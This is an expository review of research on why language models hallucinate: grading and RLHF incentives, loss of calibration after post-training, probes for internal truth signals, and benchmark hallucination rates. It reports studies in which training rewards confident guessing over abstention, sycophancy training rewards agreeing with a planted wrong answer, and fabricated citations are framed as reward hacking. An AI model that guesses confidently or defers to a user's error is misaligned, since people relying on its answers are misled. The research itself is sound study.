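This criticism drew wide attention in September 2026, when Almeida's company TypeSafe launched Jev, a model that returns decisions and probabilities instead of conversation. *Jev创始人* (Long Yue, 2026) reports that Almeida told the a16z podcast that month that the industry had been optimising for the human judge rather than for automation since RLHF. Almeida has a commercial interest in the argument because TypeSafe promotes its own training method as an alternative. He also presented no measurements in his talk of how RLHF affects hallucination.

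The mechanism he describes is real, though, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to give answers lower scores for hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) connects this bias with the argument about grading, because a reward model that has it can penalise an honest abstention much as a benchmark does.

Base models invent facts before anyone has rated their answers, so RLHF is not the only source of guessing. It makes guessing more common when raters prefer a confident guess to an abstention or the reward model scores the guess higher, and developers can influence both. Human preferences can also favour caution, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests, so RLHF need not encourage guessing.

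### Telling the explanations apart

To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to change one stage of training and keep the others the same.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | How often a fact appears in the text | The base model invents more answers about facts it saw once |
| Grading | The penalty for errors, in rewards or in choosing between versions | The model stops guessing when its chance of being right is below the threshold |
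| Imitation | Whether the example answers contain facts the base model lacks | The model makes more assertions on unfamiliar questions, before any reinforcement learning |
| RLHF | How strongly the reward model prefers confident wording | Assertions rise during reinforcement learning, with no gain in knowledge |

Existing studies cover parts of this. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts appeared, but did so in simulations. Kaplan and colleagues varied the facts in the fine-tuning data, but didn't measure abstention. Kalai and colleagues changed the scoring rule in the prompt rather than in training. Outsiders usually can't run such tests on closed frontier models, because they would need the model versions from before and after each training stage.

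Changing the prompt to state that only correct answers would earn credit cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and errors by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. The model had the same knowledge under both prompts, so a gap in knowledge can't fully explain this model's guessing.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises Kalai and colleagues for naming both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes without separating the two empirically. The study proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure works that exist with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest reply would be different in each. The study also measures whether fabrication changes with post-training and with the wording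 of the prompt. It presents itself as a complement to the theory rather than a correction.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a different problem when they asked recent models to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups, and the models made many of these errors even though they gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

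Hu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to associations that are common in the pretraining text. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to get there. These tests forced a choice between two options, so they don't measure willingness to abstain. But they show that a model can have the facts it needs and still give a wrong answer. Giving credit for abstaining would prevent such an error only if the model could tell that its answer was doubtful.

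## What post-training does to a model's confidence

A model can abstain at the right times only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. After pretraining, a model's confidence tends to match its accuracy, but several studies have found that post-training weakens this match. The size of the effect depends a good deal on how researchers define confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

When a user asks who designed the Statue of Liberty, a model's token probability for "Bartholdi" might be 0.97. If the user then asks how sure it is, the model might write "85%". The answer itself might begin "I think it was" or give the name with no hedge. Most users see only this wording. Training can change the token probability, the stated percentage and the wording separately, because a grader can reward or penalise a stated percentage like any other text. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues asked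 ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for percentages and found that these were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's N answers into bins by confidence. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

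$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here B_m is a bin, acc is its share of correct answers and conf is its average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, but only 48 answers (80%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 60%, and 26 answers (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify errors. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% has an ECE of zero, but it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

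OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known example of lost calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. The report compared only these two points, so it couldn't show which stage of post-training caused the increase.

Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect a loss like this. Suppose that, on a large group of questions, a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy maximizes its expected reward by always giving the likelier answer. Training therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. A reward model that scores the likelier answer slightly higher has a similar effect. With a reward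 gap of one point and β at 0.5, the formula for the optimum raises 60% to 92%. In both cases, the token probability reflects which answer got more reward and no longer estimates how likely the answer is to be true.

### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the change in confidence in five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The researchers asked the models 22,267 short factual questions from two public datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and counted an error as confident if that mean was at least 0.95.

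| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the tuned models were confident more often overall. Mistral 7B's confident correct answers, for example, also rose from 2,378 to 4,133. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's counts, adjusts for this and rises only three- to tenfold. That is still a serious change for anyone who uses a 95% threshold to decide which answers to check.

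The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. A three-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of 0.86, so even a well-calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of such answers. Three of the five tuned models had error rates well above 14%.

Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes, including a claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. When the researchers sampled new answers with some randomness, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B repeated the same error about 70% of the time. A check that asks twice and abstains when the answers differ, like the one Kalai and colleagues tested, would therefore miss many of these errors. It can still be worth using, because only about a tenth of the tuned Mistral model's wrong answers were confident.

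Other remedies that don't change the model's parameters did little better. Huang and colleagues tried five, and none removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. Prompting one model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of its confident errors but also about a third of its correct answers.

### Every stage adds some

Huang and colleagues also followed the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage:

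| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After imitation | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. An entropy of 3.63 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and 1.94 nats to a choice among seven.

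All three stages of post-training increased the number of confident errors. Imitation came first and quadrupled it, preference training with DPO added the largest number, and verifiable rewards added another 231. The preferences used in DPO were GPT-4o's rather than people's. The increase in the final stage is the most surprising, because that stage rewarded the model for solving maths problems and following precise instructions, yet the model became more confident about trivia.

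A second series, based on Mistral 7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after imitation and rose to 655 after DPO. The fall has more to do with style than with caution, because after imitation the model answered in whole sentences, and ordinary words such as "The" or "official" have many alternatives, which lowers the average probability. With a threshold of 0.80, confident errors rose slightly, from 1,341 to 1,473. Huang and colleagues point out that first-token entropy doesn't depend on length and that it fell at both stages. But the first token of a sentence often isn't part of the answer, so low entropy there may only mean that the model usually starts its sentences the same way.

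### How much comes from the chat format

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat template, with special tokens around each turn. To find out whether the template caused the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues removed it from three tuned models:

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
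| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The paper attributes the "vast majority" of the increase to changes in the models' parameters. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, doesn't support that, since half or more of the rise disappeared without the template in two models and nearly half in the third. The comparison also isn't quite clean, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the tuned models' bare prompt left out. But a template means little to a model until post-training teaches the model to respond to it, so the part that disappears is arguably an effect of training too.

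Several of the paper's figures conflict. The Llama 3.1 base model makes 38, 63 or 23 confident errors, depending on the table. For Qwen3 8B, the increase in confident errors is 35-fold in one place and tenfold in another. Tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in the main comparison but raises it by 9 to 15 points in the breakdown by dataset. The accuracy conflict affects the calibration results, because a scoring method that marked correct chat answers as wrong would make the tuned models look more overconfident than they were. Every version of the figures shows at least a tenfold rise in confident errors for the pairs of base and tuned models that developers released, so tuning does seem to increase these errors, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

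### Where in the network the confidence appears

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers to show which token each would score highest. Huang and colleagues used it on answers in which the model ended up at least 95% confident. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the raw scores of the top two tokens stayed near zero through layer 26, then grew to more than 4 points. A 4-point gap makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up.

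The same thing happened for correct and incorrect answers, and for base and tuned models. This is partly because the researchers selected only answers that finished with high confidence, which guaranteed a large final gap. The finding shows where confidence becomes visible through the lens, but it doesn't establish that post-training acts mainly on those layers. Earlier layers may also hold information in a form that the final step can't decode, and simple classifiers trained on the middle layers did partly separate true answers from false ones.

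When a confident answer was wrong, the correct one tended to rank higher if the fact was well known. In Mistral 7B's final ranking, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA, which covers more familiar facts, and 42 on PopQA, which covers more obscure ones. The model probably never had the answers to many of the obscure questions, and post-training made it more certain of its guesses.

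### A cap on the preference margin

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO loss. The loss is −ln σ(m), where m measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Its slope is −σ(−m), which is negative for every finite m, so training on each pair keeps pushing m higher, however high it already is.

When raters disagree about a pair, their opposing choices limit the gap. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, though, so nothing pulls back if the model can fit every pair separately. The proposed remedy replaces m with the smaller of m and a cap:

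$$M_{\max} = 3.8 \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

H is the reference model's entropy on the prompt and |V| is the size of its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 if the reference model is certain, about 2.8 for Mistral 7B at an entropy of 3 nats, and 1.4 if every token is equally likely. Once a pair reaches its cap, it stops affecting the model.

The researchers trained the tuned Mistral model further on 3,000 preference pairs:

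| Passes through the data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, with cap | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The headline 35.3% reduction in confident errors comes from the eighth pass, when ordinary DPO had badly overtrained the model. After one pass, the cap removed only 2.4% of them. The model made 1,615 confident errors before any of this training, so the cap mostly kept the number from growing further and left nearly all of the earlier increase in place. Even with the cap, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes. On Qwen3 8B, ordinary DPO hadn't inflated the gaps, and the cap made no real difference.

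### Rewarding agreement directly

If preference training harms calibration partly by rewarding agreement with users, a reward for agreement alone should harm it too. Sahoo tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026). Sahoo trained one copy with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo trained another copy to imitate 3,000 correct trivia answers, then compared both with the original model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

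The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after imitation training and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The difference of 0.006 between the first and last is small, and chance alone would produce one at least that large 38% of the time. This experiment didn't produce the "collapse" in the paper's title, though Sahoo thinks stronger training might.

The experiment is also a weak test of the idea. The training was short, and the model had tended to resist the planted error beforehand, correcting it in two of three sampled replies. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning, so the model had probably lost some calibration before the experiment began.

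Sahoo fitted a simple adjustment to the answer probabilities on 200 questions and applied it to the other 800. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original. If a small adjustment can correct much of the miscalibration, the model's probabilities still contain information about which answers are doubtful. Open-ended answers are harder to correct because they have no fixed set of options whose probabilities can be adjusted.

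### Training for reasoning

Reinforcement learning on maths and code has produced models that reason at length before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them hallucinate more. The worry spread in April 2025, when OpenAI published results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. Its reasoning model o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, the newer o3 on 33%, and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. But o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%), and OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false.

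Linxin Song and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning could reduce how often a model declines unanswerable questions by more than 80%. This is the expected effect of a reward that treats "I don't know" as an error. Tülu 3's confident errors also rose during its last training stage, which suggests the same effect.

Zijun Yao and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models generally hallucinated less after first imitating examples of reasoning and then training on verifiable rewards, but that models given only one of the two stages hallucinated more. These findings can all be true, because "training for reasoning" covers several methods and the studies measure different things.

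### How often deployed models guess

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

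This formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise abstained or got part of it right. The rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

That was the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out most of the missing figures:

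| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess on. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, which means it answers somewhere between 12% and 21% of all questions incorrectly.

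Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then 2%, while Artificial Analysis measured about 50% for the same model. Rates can also differ between versions of the same test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate for that model of 15% on the previous question set and 4% on the current one. The firm says the update removed saturated questions, presumably ones that most models already answered correctly. That alone would hardly explain the drop, since the rate excludes correct answers.

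The September figures also show that a lower rate can come with fewer correct answers. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and about 19% wrongly, while Argon answered 50% correctly and about 7.5% wrongly. Subtracting one point for each error gives them almost equal net scores, 43 and 42. Subtracting three points would put Argon ahead by about 28 to 6.

Comparisons between successive models from the same company suggest that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. It fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A small gain in knowledge can't produce changes of that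 size, so something must have changed what the models do when they lack an answer. On the current question set, however, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

These figures also bear on the dispute about reasoning. Argon's 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% both come from models at their highest reasoning settings, so a model can reason at length and still rarely guess. But more reasoning may increase guessing somewhat within one model, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

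Outsiders can't tell which part of training caused the spread, because each new model may have new pretraining data, example answers, rewards and built-in instructions. So they can't conclude from a rate of 59% that human feedback caused the guessing, or from 4% that Google used less of it. The test also doesn't measure calibration. Argon left about half the questions without a full answer, and its score doesn't show how many of those it would have got right if it had tried.

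## Whether models have an internal check on truth

One popular explanation for confident errors is that language models lack an internal fact checker. People can mean at least four things by this:

- No part of the model compares a statement with the world.
- Nothing inside the model tracks whether a statement is true.
- Something inside tracks it but doesn't govern the answer.
- No internal signal can supply a fact that the model never learned.

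If nothing inside a model tracks truth, only outside information can make its answers more accurate. If something does but has little effect on the answers, different training might increase that effect.

A model that answers without tools cannot compare its statements with the world, because it works only from its parameters and the text in front of it. If a library changed its Sunday hours yesterday, the same question about those hours still produces the same activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) as it did last week. Any check inside the model would therefore give the same result for "10 a.m. to 4 p.m.", even though the statement was true last week and is now false. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, which a model need not represent.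 A model with a search tool can compare its answer with a web page, but the fact then comes from the page.

### How a probe works

At every layer, a network holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list, h, and calculates

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers run a model on statements they have labelled true or false and fit the weights w and the constant b to the labels. They then test the probe on statements they left out. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Since w picks out a direction in the space of activations, researchers often call it a truth direction.

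The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to give false statements higher values than true ones. The AUC depends only on the order of the values, so the cutoff between "true" and "false" doesn't affect it.

A high AUC shows that a probe can decode truth from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this information. For example, the activations presumably also encode whether the user typed in capital letters, and a probe could detect that even if it had no effect on the answer.

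A probe may also read something that only correlates with truth. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Without the premises, which are needed to judge validity, a probe still reached 0.82. Many of the invalid conclusions were negated sentences, which looked less plausible even on their own. Removing the premises mattered far more when an invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, lowering the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59.

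In a second experiment, the models wrote their own conclusions. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that they detected anything a reader couldn't learn from the output.

Researchers have to change a model's activations to test whether it uses what a probe decodes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations and watch whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they replace the activations at chosen points with those from another model or another run.

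### What the activations track

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models could estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. In one of their methods, now known as P(True), the model receives its own answer as input and outputs a probability that the answer is true. In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that contain the answer and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. Their probes transferred poorly from one type of task to another, which raised the question of whether models have one signal for truth or many.

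Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both a general representation of truth and representations specific to certain kinds of statement. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, and probes trained on one kind worked well on the others.

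Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements failed on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They treated the model's first answer as its belief and collected the cases in which it switched to the user's answer. The probes scored about 0.55 on these cases, close to chance. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including sycophancy. The activations therefore contain a general truth direction, although training on a single kind of statement may not find it.

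After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues could still train probes that worked on one kind of statement and were near chance on the rest. Other directions worked for some kinds of statement but not others. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed, since the direction a probe finds depends on its training examples.

It is less clear how much of this is truth rather than something close to it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the two names often occur together, it is recalling an association, much as it does when it correctly says that Paris is the capital of France. Cheang and colleagues found that the activations for such errors largely overlap with those for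 correct answers, so the standard detection methods miss them.

Activations also often add little to the information already in the prompt or output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe was at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt at predicting whether an answer was correct. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), combining activations with information from the output raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.06 across two models and two tasks.

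*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that P(True) and similar methods did worse than probes on popular misconceptions. They scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) did about as well as the probes. The paper's explanation is that a model asserts misconceptions confidently, so its output probabilities reflect what it believes rather than whether the belief is correct. But the probes were trained on examples labelled by a person, so they may have learned partly what popular myths look like.

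The models in these studies contain internal information that tracks truth to some extent. Researchers can decode a mixture of recall, plausibility and learned associations, which matches the truth well on familiar material and poorly where the training text was misleading.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model may contain an internal signal that it lacks a fact. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. They found a group of features that favour declining to answer and are active by default. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model declines. The researchers could make the model invent a sport for Batkin by changing these features.

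The mechanism responds to the name rather than to the fact in question. If a model recognises a researcher's name but has learned none of their papers, the recognition can still switch off the default, and the model then makes up a title.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related signals using sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into separate directions. Some of these directions indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering a chat model along them made it refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about ones it didn't. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, but the directions still controlled the chat model's refusals, so chat training had apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

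Models use such a signal with different results. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that, when asked about little-known people, some models often declined to answer while others always produced a confident biography.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the activations at the answer tokens, then fitted a classifier that could use only a few neurons. It used fewer than one in a thousand, and about one in 100,000 in two of the models.

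On balanced sets of new answers, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier had these accuracies:

| Model | Trivia questions | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 69.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% |

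The last column covers questions such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. The classifier gave a usable warning for five of the models but did worse than guessing for Llama 3.1 8B. The good results may be partly due to an easier task. The only accurate response to such a question is to decline or to point out that the thing doesn't exist, so the classifier may have been distinguishing refusals from assertions. Gao and colleagues compared their neurons with an equal number of random ones but not with the model's own output probabilities, so the table doesn't show that the neurons add anything to those probabilities.

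When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when challenged, and obey harmful instructions. Weakening the neurons generally had the opposite effect, though not smoothly in every model. They interpret the neurons as promoting compliance in general rather than storing particular errors.

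They also traced the neurons to pretraining. Classifiers fitted on the tuned models predicted hallucinations in the base models better than chance in every case. Instruction tuning changed these neurons' weights less than the average neuron's, much less in Mistral Small but only somewhat less in several other models. RLHF therefore didn't create the tendency these neurons carry, although it could still strengthen or weaken that tendency's effect on answers.

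An internal signal that a fact is missing doesn't supply the fact. The closest to a direct test comes from Villuri and colleagues, who described an ant's moves on a grid and asked a model whether the ant ended at a given point. A probe reached an AUC of 0.70 on short paths, which the model could partly follow, but only 0.58 on longer paths, where the model's answers were also little better than chance. The probe found almost nothing on the longer paths because the model hadn't worked out the answer. A model can't work out a fact like a library's hours from anything else, so the claim that no internal signal can supply such a fact still holds.

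### Signals that don't reach the answer

In the reasoning task, Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, although half the conclusions were invalid. The probe could still distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, even in unfamiliar forms of argument. Most of that information was already in the model's output probabilities, so the probe's success does not show that the information was hidden from the model's output.

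The researchers calculated a margin for each question by subtracting the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, but it was above zero for every question, so the model always answered "YES". For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 5 and an invalid one has a margin of 3, the model answers "YES" to both, although a threshold of 4 would separate them. Using a single higher threshold for all questions raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

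The 4-billion-parameter model answered 93% of the questions correctly without help, and the probe's AUC was only 0.01 higher than the margin's. The base version of the smallest model already showed the bias towards "YES", so preference training didn't cause it. The tasks were synthetic, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a larger gap at larger scale. Eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, had to identify the direction of causation in examples that contradict common sense. Probes identified it with over 90% accuracy, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 47.5% and always answering "no" 52.5%, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of these results, but not the 35%.

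*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model distinguished hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUC of 0.98, while the model's written answers caught 45% of the hazards. The 53-percentage-point gap that the paper reports between these figures has no clear meaning, because an AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while a detection rate depends on where the threshold is set. Still, the model missed more than half of the hazards, and its activations contained information that could have helped it catch many of them.

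A model's assertions can also change while the internal signal stays much the same. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found this in models playing historical characters. The simulated shop assistants' claims likewise changed far more than their measured beliefs.

Steering tests more directly whether a truth direction affects answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B while it compared the correct answer to a factual question with a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered them by about 7%, even though it was best at detecting truth across datasets. When the model initially favoured the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing, so a direction can be useful for monitoring a model without being useful for correcting it.

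In the same study, probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training had moved the representation of sycophancy further from that of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But in the three small models that Yang and colleagues tested, the base versions gave up correct answers most often, which fits poorly with this explanation.

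### What post-training changes

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that representation into an answer (the readout). The study covered six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In the main task, a model classified a German text as written by a person or by an AI. The task doesn't require recalling facts, because the evidence is in the text.

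There were three sets of texts: chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock measured how well the models' preference for "AI" over "human" separated the two classes, using a statistic called sensitivity:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUC})$$

Here z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means performance at chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and 2 to an AUC of 0.92. A negative d′ means that the model preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, so a bias towards one answer can't make it negative.

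Probes separated the classes well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple word counts did about as well or better, so the clues were ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it. Post-training lowered the d′ of these answers by 0.34 on average, with declines in 14 of 18 comparisons. The effect depended on the prompt's wording, and d′ fell with all three versions in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

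Laubrock then used a second task for which the data are public. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here post-training had the opposite effect:

| Model | Authorship of textbook summaries, base → post-trained | Truth of negated statements, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
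| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| Olmo 2 7B | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

The highest measurable value for the negated statements was 4.54, which means that the model ranked all or nearly all the pairs correctly. Probes reached or came close to this value in every model, before and after post-training. The figures for the two Gemma base models on negated statements and for the post-trained Olmo 3 on authorship are less reliable because these models gave little probability to either permitted answer.

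A truth direction that works on simple sentences can fail when one word reverses their meaning. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements, such as one placing a city in a country, and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of Olmo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, evidently because it detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Both base models also answered "False" to almost every negated statement. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the true negated statements higher.

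Laubrock also tested affirmative statements on a wide range of facts. The answers changed little because they were already close to what the probes could decode. For Olmo 2, the answers had a d′ of 1.79 before post-training and 1.84 afterwards, against 2.15 for the base model's probe. Post-training helped when the model contained information that its answers did not fully reflect, but a better readout could help little when the model lacked the information.

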